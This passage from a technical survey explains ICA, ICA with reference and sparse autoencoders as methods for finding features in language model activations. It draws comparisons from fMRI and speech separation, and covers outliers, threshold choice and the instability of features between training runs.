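Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so a single extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Klotz and Rohlén write that a typical false solution in muscle recordings is a component consisting of one spike, which has very high kurtosis but corresponds to no motor neuron.

The same thing could easily happen with activations, as a rough calculation shows. After whitening, a million activations in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared length of 4,096. If $w$ points at one activation of this average size, the output on that token is √4,096 = 64, and the token adds 64⁴ / 1,000,000, or about 17, to the kurtosis. If the activation is five times as long, it adds about 10,500. A real feature present on 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of only 95, so a search for the highest kurtosis would select the outlier.

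The usual protection is a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power. The update has a general form,

$$w^{+} = E[z\,g(w^\top z)] - E[g'(w^\top z)]\,w$$

and setting $g(y) = y^3$ gives the kurtosis version. The most common alternative is $g(y) = \tanh y$, the derivative of $\log\cosh y$. For large values $\log\cosh y$ is close to $|y| - 0.69$, so it grows only in proportion to $y$. The long activation that added 10,500 to the kurtosis adds about 0.0003 to the average of $\log\cosh y$.

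Klotz and Rohlén studied objectives based on $|y|^a$ and found that a lower exponent $a$ gives outliers less influence but is worse at separating motor neurons with similar signals. In their examples, the best exponent was 1.9 for weak, variable spikes that were easy to tell apart from other neurons' spikes, and 5.5 for strong, consistent spikes that were hard to tell apart. No single exponent is best for every source, and there is no obvious reason to expect network features to be different.

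### ICA on language models

Outliers are a practical problem in language models, where a few tokens have extremely large activations. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) adapts FastICA to handle them. Liu and Han wanted to use less computing power than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require, and ICA needs no dictionary training. Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

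They studied three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million residual-stream activations at random token positions in the text dataset Pile-10k, with each document cut off at 1,024 tokens. They then ran parallel FastICA with $\log\cosh$ as the contrast function.

Before centring, they divided each activation by its length so that no token could dominate because its activation was large. This step is nonlinear because the length depends on which features are active. A strong feature shrinks the values of all the others on the same token, so the mixing model holds only approximately.

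Liu and Han also relaxed the test for convergence. Standard FastICA accepts a result only when every component has settled, so a few slow components can cause a whole layer to fail. They accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. On GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure succeeded in 2 of 12 layers. Dividing by length raised this to 8, the looser test alone raised it to 6, and the two together raised it to 10, with 21.5% fewer iterations.

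#### Kurtosis

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of ICA components, random directions, and directions from public SAE dictionaries. In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions were clearly less Gaussian, and the ICA components were the least Gaussian.

ICA predictably came first, since FastICA searches for exactly this property. The SAE result is more informative, because SAE training rewards sparse reconstruction and not kurtosis. But the gap between ICA and SAEs may be partly an artefact. Liu and Han computed the ICA values with extraction filters but used the SAEs' feature directions as filters. As the example of reading and adding a feature showed, a direction used this way also picks up overlapping features, and the mixture looks more Gaussian than the individual features.

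#### Human inspection

Annotators examined 50 components per model, drawn at random from those that had converged. For each, they read the texts with the highest scores, proposed a label and tested it on new prompts. One GPT-2 component scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. This supported the label "gaming language". Annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second annotator checked these 127 labels with more prompts, fully supporting 121 and partly supporting the other six.

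These figures are high, but the annotators did not audit SAE latents or random directions the same way, so the audit can't show that ICA components are easier to interpret than the alternatives. Many of the components were also simple, with 98 recorded as patterns in a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as a first letter.

Selecting for high kurtosis may favour components that depend on little text. Liu and Han measured how much text a component depends on by giving the model longer and longer stretches of the preceding text, up to 11 tokens, until the component reappeared among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. ICA could therefore have more difficulty finding a feature that depends on a whole passage, such as whether a speaker is being sarcastic, than one for a particular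 word.

The audit also illustrates the ambiguities that Comon's theorem leaves. A component for the word "after" scores about −22 when the word appears and close to zero otherwise, so its negative scores mark the word. An investigator's chosen property may also lack a component of its own. In a paragraph that used "bank" for both a financial institution and the edge of a river, Liu and Han found no single component that separated the two senses. Each occurrence activated a different mixture of components, with labels such as "financial", "water" and "follows 'a'".

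#### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han then ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier recognises a category, such as world news, from the few components whose average values differ most between that category and the rest. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than principal component analysis, which chooses directions by how much the activations vary along them. This suggests that distance from a Gaussian is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

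The intervention test sets the components most strongly associated with a category to zero and measures how much this affects classifiers for that category and for the others. A good set affects the classifiers for its own category but not the others. ICA outperformed the public SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were set to zero, but the SAEs became more competitive as the number grew and sometimes did better than ICA. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

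Both tests use labels to pick the components, so the results measure ICA followed by a reference.

#### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most matches were moderate. Among the audited GPT-2 components, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.10, the median example had 0.44 and the highest was 0.75. The figures for the other two models were similar. A random vector's best match among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16, so the component at 0.10 has no real counterpart in the SAE, and the match at 0.44 is far closer than chance would explain.

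An ICA component and its nearest SAE latent can behave similarly even when the cosine similarity between them is moderate. The component for "after" had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest latent, which was the most active in the dictionary on the text where the component was strongest. For the "water" component, the cosine was 0.10, and the nearest latent was inactive on the corresponding text. SAE latents tended to peak on one or two tokens, whereas some ICA components stayed active across a series of related words, such as "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

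#### The earlier verdict on ICA

These results contrast with the first comparisons, which tested several methods in 2023 on the hidden units of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each direction from texts that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the activations on other texts. Each direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. ICA directions scored no higher than individual neurons, while an early SAE beat both. Barez and colleagues also report that this early work found no interpretability advantage for ICA.

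Liu and Han attribute the poor results largely to off-the-shelf software that fails on language model activations, and the GPT-2 result (2 of 12 layers) makes this plausible. But they also used different models and tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method researchers have underestimated.

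### How much ambiguity ICA removes

A component with a convincing label could still be an accident of one training run. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, therefore separate two properties that researchers often conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the same model produces the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the real factors that produced the data. A representation can be the same after every training run without matching those factors.

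Their definitions allow an error of $\epsilon$ because real networks are unlikely to agree exactly. They prove that two training runs give nearly the same activations in an internal layer, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the network's outputs are identifiable and the later layers do not stretch or squeeze distances very much. Whitening and ICA then remove the remaining ambiguity except for the order and sign of the components. The error becomes $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$, where $K$ and $K'$ depend on the covariance of the activations and on the function that ICA uses to measure departure from a Gaussian.

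To see how well this works in practice, they took pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but separate training runs. The benchmark was the best rigid alignment of the two, which requires running both networks on the same inputs and matching their activations one by one. ICA gets no such pairs to learn from. They then asked how much of the benchmark's improvement over a mere reordering of the dimensions ICA could achieve:

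| Network | Error after reordering | Error after ICA | Error after best rigid alignment | Share achieved by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

The highest share, 59%, was for a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input. Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA resolves much of the remaining ambiguity. But for the language model in the table, ICA achieved only a quarter of the improvement, so the guarantee of "order and sign only" describes an ideal case.

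Structural identifiability requires stronger assumptions. The real factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues tested this on four sets of images with known factors, such as the colour and position of an object. They trained an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and applied ICA to the compressed version. One of their measures, the degree to which each component depends on a single factor, rose from an average of 0.39 without ICA to 0.65 with it. The best specialised method reached 0.59.

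They also applied ICA to a large network for microscope images of cells, where differences between batches of experiments can hide biological effects. They trained decision trees to tell whether researchers had altered a particular gene, and tested them on batches not seen in training. Decision trees examine one coordinate at a time, so their results depend on the choice of axes. For the gene MTOR, accuracy was 0.690 with whitening alone, 0.705 with ICA and 0.679 with whitening followed by a random rotation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ICA scored highest for all six genes, beating whitening alone by 0.004 to 0.025. These gains are small, but the random rotation did not produce them, so they come from the particular axes that ICA finds.

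## Independent component analysis with a reference

When FastICA starts from a random point, the investigator cannot choose in advance which feature it will find. ICA with reference (ICA-R) lets the investigator guide the search with a reference signal. The output must be far from Gaussian, as in ordinary ICA, and must also resemble the reference. *Approach and applications of constrained ICA* (Lu and Rajapakse, 2005) presented ICA-R as one application of a general framework for adding constraints to ICA. Many of its uses since then have been medical. For instance, an engineer removing eye blinks from a brain recording needs only one source and knows roughly what it looks like.

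### The constrained problem

Let $y = w^\top x$ be the output of a filter and $r$ the reference, with both means subtracted and the variance of $r$ set to one. ICA-R looks for the filter that maximizes

$$J(y) = \big(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2$$

where $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable with variance one and $G$ is a function such as $\log\cosh$. $J$ approximates negentropy, a measure of how far a distribution is from a Gaussian with the same variance. The output has to meet two conditions:

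$$E[y^2] = 1, \qquad E[yr] \ge \rho$$

The first constraint fixes the scale of the output, so $E[yr]$ is the correlation between output and reference, and the threshold $\rho$ is the lowest correlation the investigator will accept. Some versions use the mean squared difference instead, which is equivalent because $E[(y-r)^2] = 2 - 2E[yr]$.

Lu and Rajapakse solve the problem with an augmented Lagrangian, a single function that combines the objective with penalties for breaking the conditions. With $h = (E[y^2]-1)^2$, the function to minimize is

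$$L = -J(y) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big(\max\{0,\ \mu + \gamma(\rho - E[yr])\}^2 - \mu^2\Big) + \lambda h + \frac{\gamma}{2}h^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number, and the multipliers $\mu$ and $\lambda$ control how heavily the two violations count. The algorithm adjusts the multipliers after every step:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \mu + \gamma(\rho - E[yr])\}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \gamma h$$

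So $\mu$ grows while the output is too far from the reference and shrinks once it is close enough. The filter itself changes by

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{D}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Big(k\,E[g(y)x] + \mu\,E[rx] - 4\lambda(E[y^2]-1)E[yx]\Big)$$

where $g$ is the derivative of $G$, $k = 2(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)])$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $D = 8\lambda - k\,E[g'(y)]$ stands in for the curvature of $L$.

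*A fast algorithm for one-unit ICA-R* (2007) introduced a simpler version. As Mi (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis with Reference*, describes it, the data are white from the start and $w$ returns to length one after every step, so the term with $\lambda$ drops out:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{D}\big(k\,E[g(y)z] + \mu\,E[rz]\big), \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

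This takes about half as long and gives components of the same quality.

The first term in the brackets moves the output away from a Gaussian. The second moves the filter towards $E[rz]$, the least-squares regression filter in whitened coordinates. Once the output is close enough to the reference, $\mu$ can fall to zero, leaving only the first term. This is the main difference from regression, which keeps the contamination in the reference. ICA-R needs the reference to bring the search near the right feature, and the shape of the output's distribution can then guide the search to the feature itself.

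### The reference as a starting point

The simplest variant has no threshold. The investigator whitens the activations and runs FastICA for a single component, starting from $E[rz]$ instead of a random vector. *A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (2014) shows that the correct filter for each source is a fixed point of the one-component algorithm, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm can return any of the sources, depending on where it starts.

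The impure reference from the regression example shows what a good start can do. There

$$r = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2 + \text{noise}$$

where feature 1 is the target and feature 2 is a distractor. Regression gives a blend with half as much of the distractor as of the target, which correlates with the target at 0.89.

Now use this blend as the start and apply the kurtosis update. If $t$ is the ratio of distractor to target in the output and the distractor's excess kurtosis is $k$ times the target's, one update changes $t$ to $kt^3$. The results depend heavily on $k$:

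| | Equal kurtosis | Distractor's kurtosis six times the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Start (regression) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one update | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| After two updates | 0.002 | 2.5 |
| After three updates | less than 0.00000001 | 97 |

If the kurtoses are equal, two updates remove nearly all of the contamination, but the same reference leads to the wrong feature when their ratio is six to one.

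The method also works well when the reference correlates slightly with many other features. With the reference that correlated at 0.6 with the target and at 0.1 with each of 50 other features, the regression output had a correlation of only 0.65 with the target. If all the features have the same kurtosis, one update reduces the weight of each other feature relative to the target from 1/6 to 1/216, which raises the correlation with the target to 0.999.

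With this start, FastICA's usual rule selects the feature with the largest product of its correlation with the reference and the square root of its excess kurtosis. In the six-to-one case, this product is 0.6 for the target (taking its kurtosis as one) and 0.3 × √6 = 0.73 for the distractor. With these correlations, the search finds the distractor whenever its kurtosis is more than four times the target's. Mi derives a similar rule with a cube root, which would wrongly predict that the search finds the target here. The cube root only determines which feature is larger after one update, when the target is still larger by 1 to 0.75.

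Large differences in kurtosis are likely in a neural network because some features are rare. If a yes/no target is present on 10% of inputs and a distractor on 2.8%, the distractor's kurtosis is six times the target's. If the distractor is present on only 1% of inputs, its kurtosis is about 19 times the target's. At that ratio, a reference that correlates at 0.6 with the target leads to the distractor if it correlates at 0.14 or more with the distractor.

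### What the threshold does

A threshold should prevent the search from drifting to a distractor. Mi states the usual rule, which is to set the threshold between the target's correlation with the reference and that of the next highest source. If the threshold is too high, no source qualifies, and if it is too low, the search may return the wrong one. In the example, any value above 0.3 and up to 0.6 follows the rule.

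The regression output has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.67$ with the reference, the highest that any mixture of the two features can reach. The next table shows the results of a kurtosis search that starts from this output, under different thresholds. In each pair, the first number is the search result's correlation with the target and the second is its correlation with the distractor.

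| Threshold | Equal kurtosis | Six to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.48 and 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.98 and 0.21 | 0.76 and 0.65 |
| 0.67 | 0.92 and 0.40 | 0.87 and 0.49 |

With equal kurtosis, the threshold is unnecessary, and setting it above 0.6 makes the result worse by excluding the pure target. In the six-to-one case, a threshold of 0.55 follows the usual rule, but the search stops at a mixture that is mostly distractor. Even 0.60, the target's exact correlation with the reference, gives a poor result. Raising the threshold further moves the output back towards the regression blend, so no threshold in this column does better than regression alone.

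A better optimizer would not solve this. At a threshold of 0.55, the mixture's excess kurtosis is 3.6 times that of the pure target, so the mixture is the correct solution to the problem as posed. But the failure can be detected. The output's correlation with the reference equals the threshold exactly, because only the constraint stops the search from moving further from the reference. A pure source would normally have a correlation above the threshold, so an output exactly at the threshold may be a mixture.

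### Restarts and a cleaner reference

The original algorithm can also fail when a good solution exists. Mi mixed two artificial sources with similar kurtosis and used a reference that correlated with them at 0.89 and 0.42. The threshold was 0.6, so only the first source qualified. Some runs found it, but others got stuck at a false solution. Multiplying the filter from that solution by the mixing matrix shows that its output correlated with the wanted source at only 0.21 and with the other at 0.97.

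These runs went wrong because the multiplier $\mu$ falls to zero when the search enters the permitted region, and part of that region slopes towards the other source. The search follows that slope out of the region, $\mu$ rises until it pushes the search back, and the cycle repeats. The runs started from small random vectors. Starting from the regression direction would have been safe, since its ratio of 0.47 is well below the dividing line of about 0.93 for these two sources.

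Mi's remedy is to stop a run when $\mu$ starts to rise for a second time, or when the approximate curvature has the wrong sign, and to restart from a point at right angles to the earlier starting points. Mi tested this with 1,000 runs for each of four artificial sources, using one of the mixed signals as the reference for each source. The earlier fast algorithm ended at a false solution in 112 to 210 of the 1,000 runs, depending on the source. Mi's algorithm never ended at a false solution and took only slightly longer on average.

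Restarts would probably help less with activations, because a random start in 4,096 dimensions has a weight of only about 1/64 on each feature. The reference therefore supplies nearly all of the initial movement, and it adds the target and the distractor in the same two-to-one ratio every time. In the six-to-one case, most restarts would end at the same mixture.

Mi's other proposal, reference deflation, suits this case better. If a run returns an unwanted component $y$, the investigator subtracts its contribution from the reference and tries again:

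$$r' = r - E[ry]\,y$$

In the six-to-one example without a threshold, the first run returns the pure distractor. Subtracting it leaves $r' = 0.6s_1 + \text{noise}$, and the second run finds the target. Their correlations with the original reference, 0.3 for the distractor and 0.6 for the target, then show which component to keep. A threshold of 0.55 would have prevented this because the first run would have returned a mixture. Subtracting that mixture leaves $0.34s_1 - 0.18s_2$, in which the distractor is slightly larger relative to the target than before. Mi also recommends a loose threshold when using deflation.

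With deflation, the reference can be contaminated as long as it correlates more strongly with the target than with any other single feature. But if labels for French text correlate more strongly with recipes than with French, the procedure will return a clean cooking feature and rank it first.

Mi tested the method on a well-known recording from eight electrodes on a pregnant woman's skin, aiming to separate the baby's heartbeat from the mother's. The reference was the first channel, in which the baby's heartbeat is visible, and the threshold was only 0.1. The mother's heartbeat tended to come out first, but deflation produced the baby's within three runs. The mother's heartbeat was stronger and also had higher excess kurtosis, at 24.3 for its first component compared with 7.6 for the baby's. No separate recording of the baby's heart was available, so Mi had to judge the result largely by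 its appearance.

Deflation changes only the reference, so it does not force the components to be uncorrelated, as FastICA does. This could be a further advantage for activations, where features are often correlated. Mi mixed four photographs, including two faces whose pixel values correlated at 0.60, and compared the recovered images with the originals. ICA-R recovered the two faces with signal-to-noise ratios of 26.0 and 7.3 decibels, compared with 10.6 and 4.1 for FastICA. The test used a single set of four images, so the gain may differ on other data.

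### Thresholds in brain imaging

The largest tests of constrained ICA come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in tens of thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers use ICA to find networks of voxels that are active together. Each component is a map with one value per voxel, and the reference is often a template map of a known network. Voxels correspond to tokens in a language model.

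In this field the threshold has a second purpose. In *A constrained ICA-EMD Model for Group Level fMRI Analysis* (2019), Wein, Tomé and colleagues adjust it to choose between maps that look alike across people and maps that preserve individual differences. They also build their references from the scans, by averaging similar patterns across ten people. Such a reference helps match components between people but, unlike a human label, cannot supply information from outside the data.

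A single fixed threshold works badly if some references are better than others. Vu, Laport and colleagues (2023) show this in *Constrained Independent Vector Analysis with Reference for Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis*. They use independent vector analysis, a form of ICA that processes many people's scans together and links the corresponding components. In their simulations, the correlation between a source and its template ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 was impossible for some sources to meet and loose for others. The method's accuracy improved as the number of templates rose from 4 to 16, then fell slightly when all 20 sources had a template.

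An earlier adaptive scheme chose, at every step, whichever value on a short list was closest to the current correlation. If that value was below the current correlation, the output already met the condition and the threshold had no effect. Vu and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- **Adaptive-reverse thresholds.** The algorithm first chooses the lowest value on a fine grid (0.01, 0.02, up to 0.99) that the output does not yet reach, which pushes the correlation up. If the multiplier $\mu$ grows past a limit, the target is evidently too ambitious, and the algorithm switches to the highest value the output does reach. When $\mu$ returns to zero, it switches back.
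- **No threshold.** The objective gains a term that rewards each component for its squared correlation with its own reference and penalizes the squared correlation of every other constrained component with that reference. A weight on this term replaces the threshold. Vu and colleagues set it to 1 for the simulations and 100 for real scans, so there is still something to tune.

In the simulations, both methods separated the sources much better than ordinary vector analysis, a fixed threshold or the earlier adaptive scheme. But the simulations favored methods that rely on their references. Each source was its own template plus noise, so apart from some overlap between the templates, there was no distractor like the one in the six-to-one example. When the reference is contaminated, the version without a threshold leaves some of the contamination in the output because it always rewards resemblance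 to the reference.

Vu and colleagues then analysed scans of 98 people, half of whom had schizophrenia, using 53 templates and 60 components. Nobody knows the true sources in real scans, so they measured how closely the results of 50 runs with different starting points agreed. The version without a threshold was the most consistent. A fixed threshold of 0.5 came second, and lowering it to 0.3 made the runs agree less. Agreement is a limited test because a method that returned the regression estimate would give the same result every time, no matter how contaminated the reference was.

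In *A Flexible Constrained ICA Approach for Multisubject fMRI Analysis*, Yang, Vu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 179 people one at a time, using an algorithm that adapted a separate threshold to each brain network in each person. This is closer to the case of a single neural network. The thresholds indicated more varied network structures in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the thresholds could help with diagnosis.

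The most thorough comparison so far is by Gois, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional Comparisons Between Constrained ICA/IVA Algorithms for Multi-Subject fMRI Data Analysis*. They ran three of these methods on scans of 228 healthy people and 201 people with schizophrenia, with the same 53 templates and 85 components each time. The correlations with the templates rose and fell together across the three methods, so they broadly agreed on which templates fitted well. They agreed much less on how the patients differed from the healthy group:

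| | Joint analysis, no threshold | Joint analysis, adaptive threshold | One person at a time, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates for which the method had the highest correlation | 17 | 36 | 0 |
| Components whose average match with the template differed between the groups | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| Pairs of components whose correlation over time differed | 29 | 10 | 17 |
| Pairs of components whose spatial overlap differed | 1 | 7 | 0 |

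The method without a threshold was again the most consistent between runs. Its maps were also almost uncorrelated with each other, which Gois and colleagues attribute to the method's penalty on components that resemble another component's template. The penalty has probably shaped this result, so a researcher who used the method to study overlap between brain networks could mistake the penalty's effect for a fact about the brain. The same could happen to an investigator who extracted several features from a neural network together and then studied how they were related.

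### References that depend on the target without correlating with it

All the methods so far need a reference that correlates with the target, but in speech processing the available signal often doesn't. For example, the output of a device that detects when someone is talking depends on that person's voice, but its correlation with the sound wave is zero because the wave is positive as often as it is negative.

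Koldovský, Málek and colleagues (2026) use references of this broader kind in *From Informed Independent Vector Extraction to Hybrid Architectures for Target Source Extraction*. They split the recording into a target and a background, which they assume are independent of each other. The reference may depend on the target in any way, but it must be independent of the background. This rules out an impure reference, such as French labels that also correlate with recipes.

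A calculation with the mixing model shows how a reference with zero correlation can still identify a direction. Suppose the target is sentiment, positive or negative, and the reference is 1 for product reviews and 0 for other texts. Sentiment averages zero in both groups but varies more among reviews. The difference of means is then zero, and so is the regression filter. But if nothing else about the activations depends on $r$, the covariances of the two groups differ by

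$$\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid r{=}1) - \mathrm{Cov}(x \mid r{=}0) = \big(\mathrm{Var}(s_1 \mid r{=}1) - \mathrm{Var}(s_1 \mid r{=}0)\big)\,a_1a_1^\top$$

The right-hand side has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the feature direction. The eigenvalues also give a partial check on the assumption. Reviews differ from other texts in vocabulary, length and much else, so the real difference would probably have many sizeable eigenvalues, which would suggest that the reference depends on more than sentiment.

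Koldovský and colleagues tested their approach on simultaneous speakers in echoing rooms, with the target speaker somewhere in a known part of the room. A small neural network detected the moments when only noise was present, and its output served as the reference for five steps of the extraction algorithm. They then trained the detector and the five steps as one system. It performed about as well as leading neural networks for the task with roughly a hundredth of the trainable parameters, and it did well in conditions absent from the training data. The neural network in this work provides the reference and is not itself searched for features.

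Their algorithm treats the background as Gaussian, which simplifies the calculation but loses some accuracy. *Gradient Algorithms for Complex Non-Gaussian Independent Component/Vector Extraction, Question of Convergence* (2018) explains that methods that extract a single source can approach the best possible accuracy only if the background is Gaussian. Otherwise, the shapes of the other sources' distributions contain useful information that only a full decomposition uses. The other features in a language model are mostly far from Gaussian, so extracting one feature alone should be somewhat less accurate than a successful full ICA.

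### From recordings to activations

No published work appears to test ICA-R on language model activations, which may not meet the conditions for ICA. A language model layer also has thousands of dimensions, whereas the heartbeat recording had eight channels and the brain studies used at most 85 components. Superposition would leave some interference in the output. Although $\log\cosh$ limits the influence of extreme tokens, the search could still converge on a rare distractor.

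Both versions use the reference only through the vector $E[rz]$, since the closeness condition is $E[yr] = w^\top E[rz] \ge \rho$. The investigator therefore needs labels only to estimate this vector. Whitening and the measure of non-Gaussianity can use any number of unlabelled samples. This could be very useful for activations, which are easy to collect without labels.

We can roughly estimate how much this could help. Suppose there are 4,096 independent features with equal kurtosis and 1,000 labelled inputs, and the reference correlates at 0.6 with the target and at zero with every other feature. In a sample of 1,000, each of the other features still correlates with the reference at about 0.03 by chance. These small errors add up, so the regression output correlates with the target at only 0.28, even if the covariance is known exactly. A single kurtosis update would raise this to 0.999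 if the unlabelled averages were exact. Real averages would be noisy, and the search would need more steps.

Here too, the search can miss the target if another feature has much higher kurtosis. Among 4,096 features, the largest chance correlation with 1,000 labels is about 0.12, which is enough to divert the search to a feature with 25 times the target's kurtosis. If the target is present on 10% of inputs, a yes/no feature present on 0.7% of inputs has kurtosis that high. With 10,000 labels, a feature would need about 250 times the target's kurtosis to divert the search, so it would have to be present on fewer than one input in a thousand.

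## Sparse autoencoders and why their features change between runs

ICA, with or without a reference, can find at most as many components as a layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that limit by learning a dictionary with many more directions. Training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights often gives two different lists of features, although many researchers had hoped an SAE would give them a complete list of a model's features.

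### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as an extraction filter, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction, which normally has length one. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero and usually keeps the others positive. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

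$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$$

Two main methods make the code sparse. In the L1 form, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a positive $\alpha$ penalizes each latent in proportion to its activity. In the TopK form, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed and $\alpha = 0$. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

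The L1 penalty makes latent values too small. Suppose a single latent has to reproduce an activation of size $s$ along its direction. Minimizing $(s-z)^2 + \alpha z$ over $z \ge 0$ gives $z = s - \alpha/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\alpha/2$, so weak features disappear. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) lists this shrinkage as a known weakness of L1. TopK avoids it, but the investigator has to choose $k$.

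### Sparsity in place of independence

ICA optimizes for independence, whereas an SAE optimizes for a dictionary that needs few active latents per input. Sparsity can also distinguish the original French and cooking features from the rotated ones in the earlier example, because a text with only one of the two features needs one active latent with the original features and two with the rotated ones.

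A text with both features needs only one latent if the dictionary contains "French plus cooking", but two if French and cooking have separate latents. Separate latents are therefore sparser overall only if texts with exactly one of the features outnumber texts with both. This is easily true of independent features that each appear in 10% of inputs, because 18% of inputs then have exactly one and 1% have both. But if most French texts are recipes and most recipes are French, the sparsest dictionary contains "French plus cooking".

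SAEs also have no equivalent of Comon's theorem for ordinary training. The loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches.

### Splitting and absorption

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe earlier findings that a larger SAE may replace one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for French text might split into latents for French recipes, French news and other kinds of French text.

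None of these latents alone corresponds to French. If French is present on 10% of inputs and four latents divide those inputs equally, each latent has a correlation of only 0.48 with French, even though the four together detect it perfectly. A smaller dictionary doesn't necessarily give the basic units either, since a second "meta" SAE can break latents down further.

Absorption is harder to notice. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the first may not activate on "lion". The loss favors this because it makes the code sparser. Suppose the activation for "lion" is $g + t$, where $g$ and $t$ are orthogonal unit vectors for the initial L and the animal. Separate latents for $g$ and $t$ need two active entries with a total value of 2. A single latent with direction $(g+t)/\sqrt2$ gives the same activation with one entry of 1.41, which lowers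 an L1 penalty and lets another latent be active under TopK.

The first latent now represents "starts with L, except for lion". An investigator could check it on dozens of other words and still miss the exception. The "lion" latent is misleading too, because adding its direction to an activation also adds the direction for an initial L.

More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption, in which other latents represent a concept in place of its main latent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million activations. The SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on all 500 million.

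### Measuring agreement between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two runs requires first pairing their latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose applied it once to the decoder directions and once to the encoder filters. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

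In their main experiment, first published in January 2025, the SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Even across nine runs of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

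Many of the unshared latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the latent. But the latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single run evidently misses patterns that another run finds.

Agreement between runs fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for L1 than for TopK. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because longer training makes absorption worse but improves agreement.

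Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data and got a similar result. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the 500-million-activation run rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the full-data level, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are the same. The runs may have had the same starting weights, since two of the three example pairs in the paper have identical index numbers in both dictionaries. If so, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

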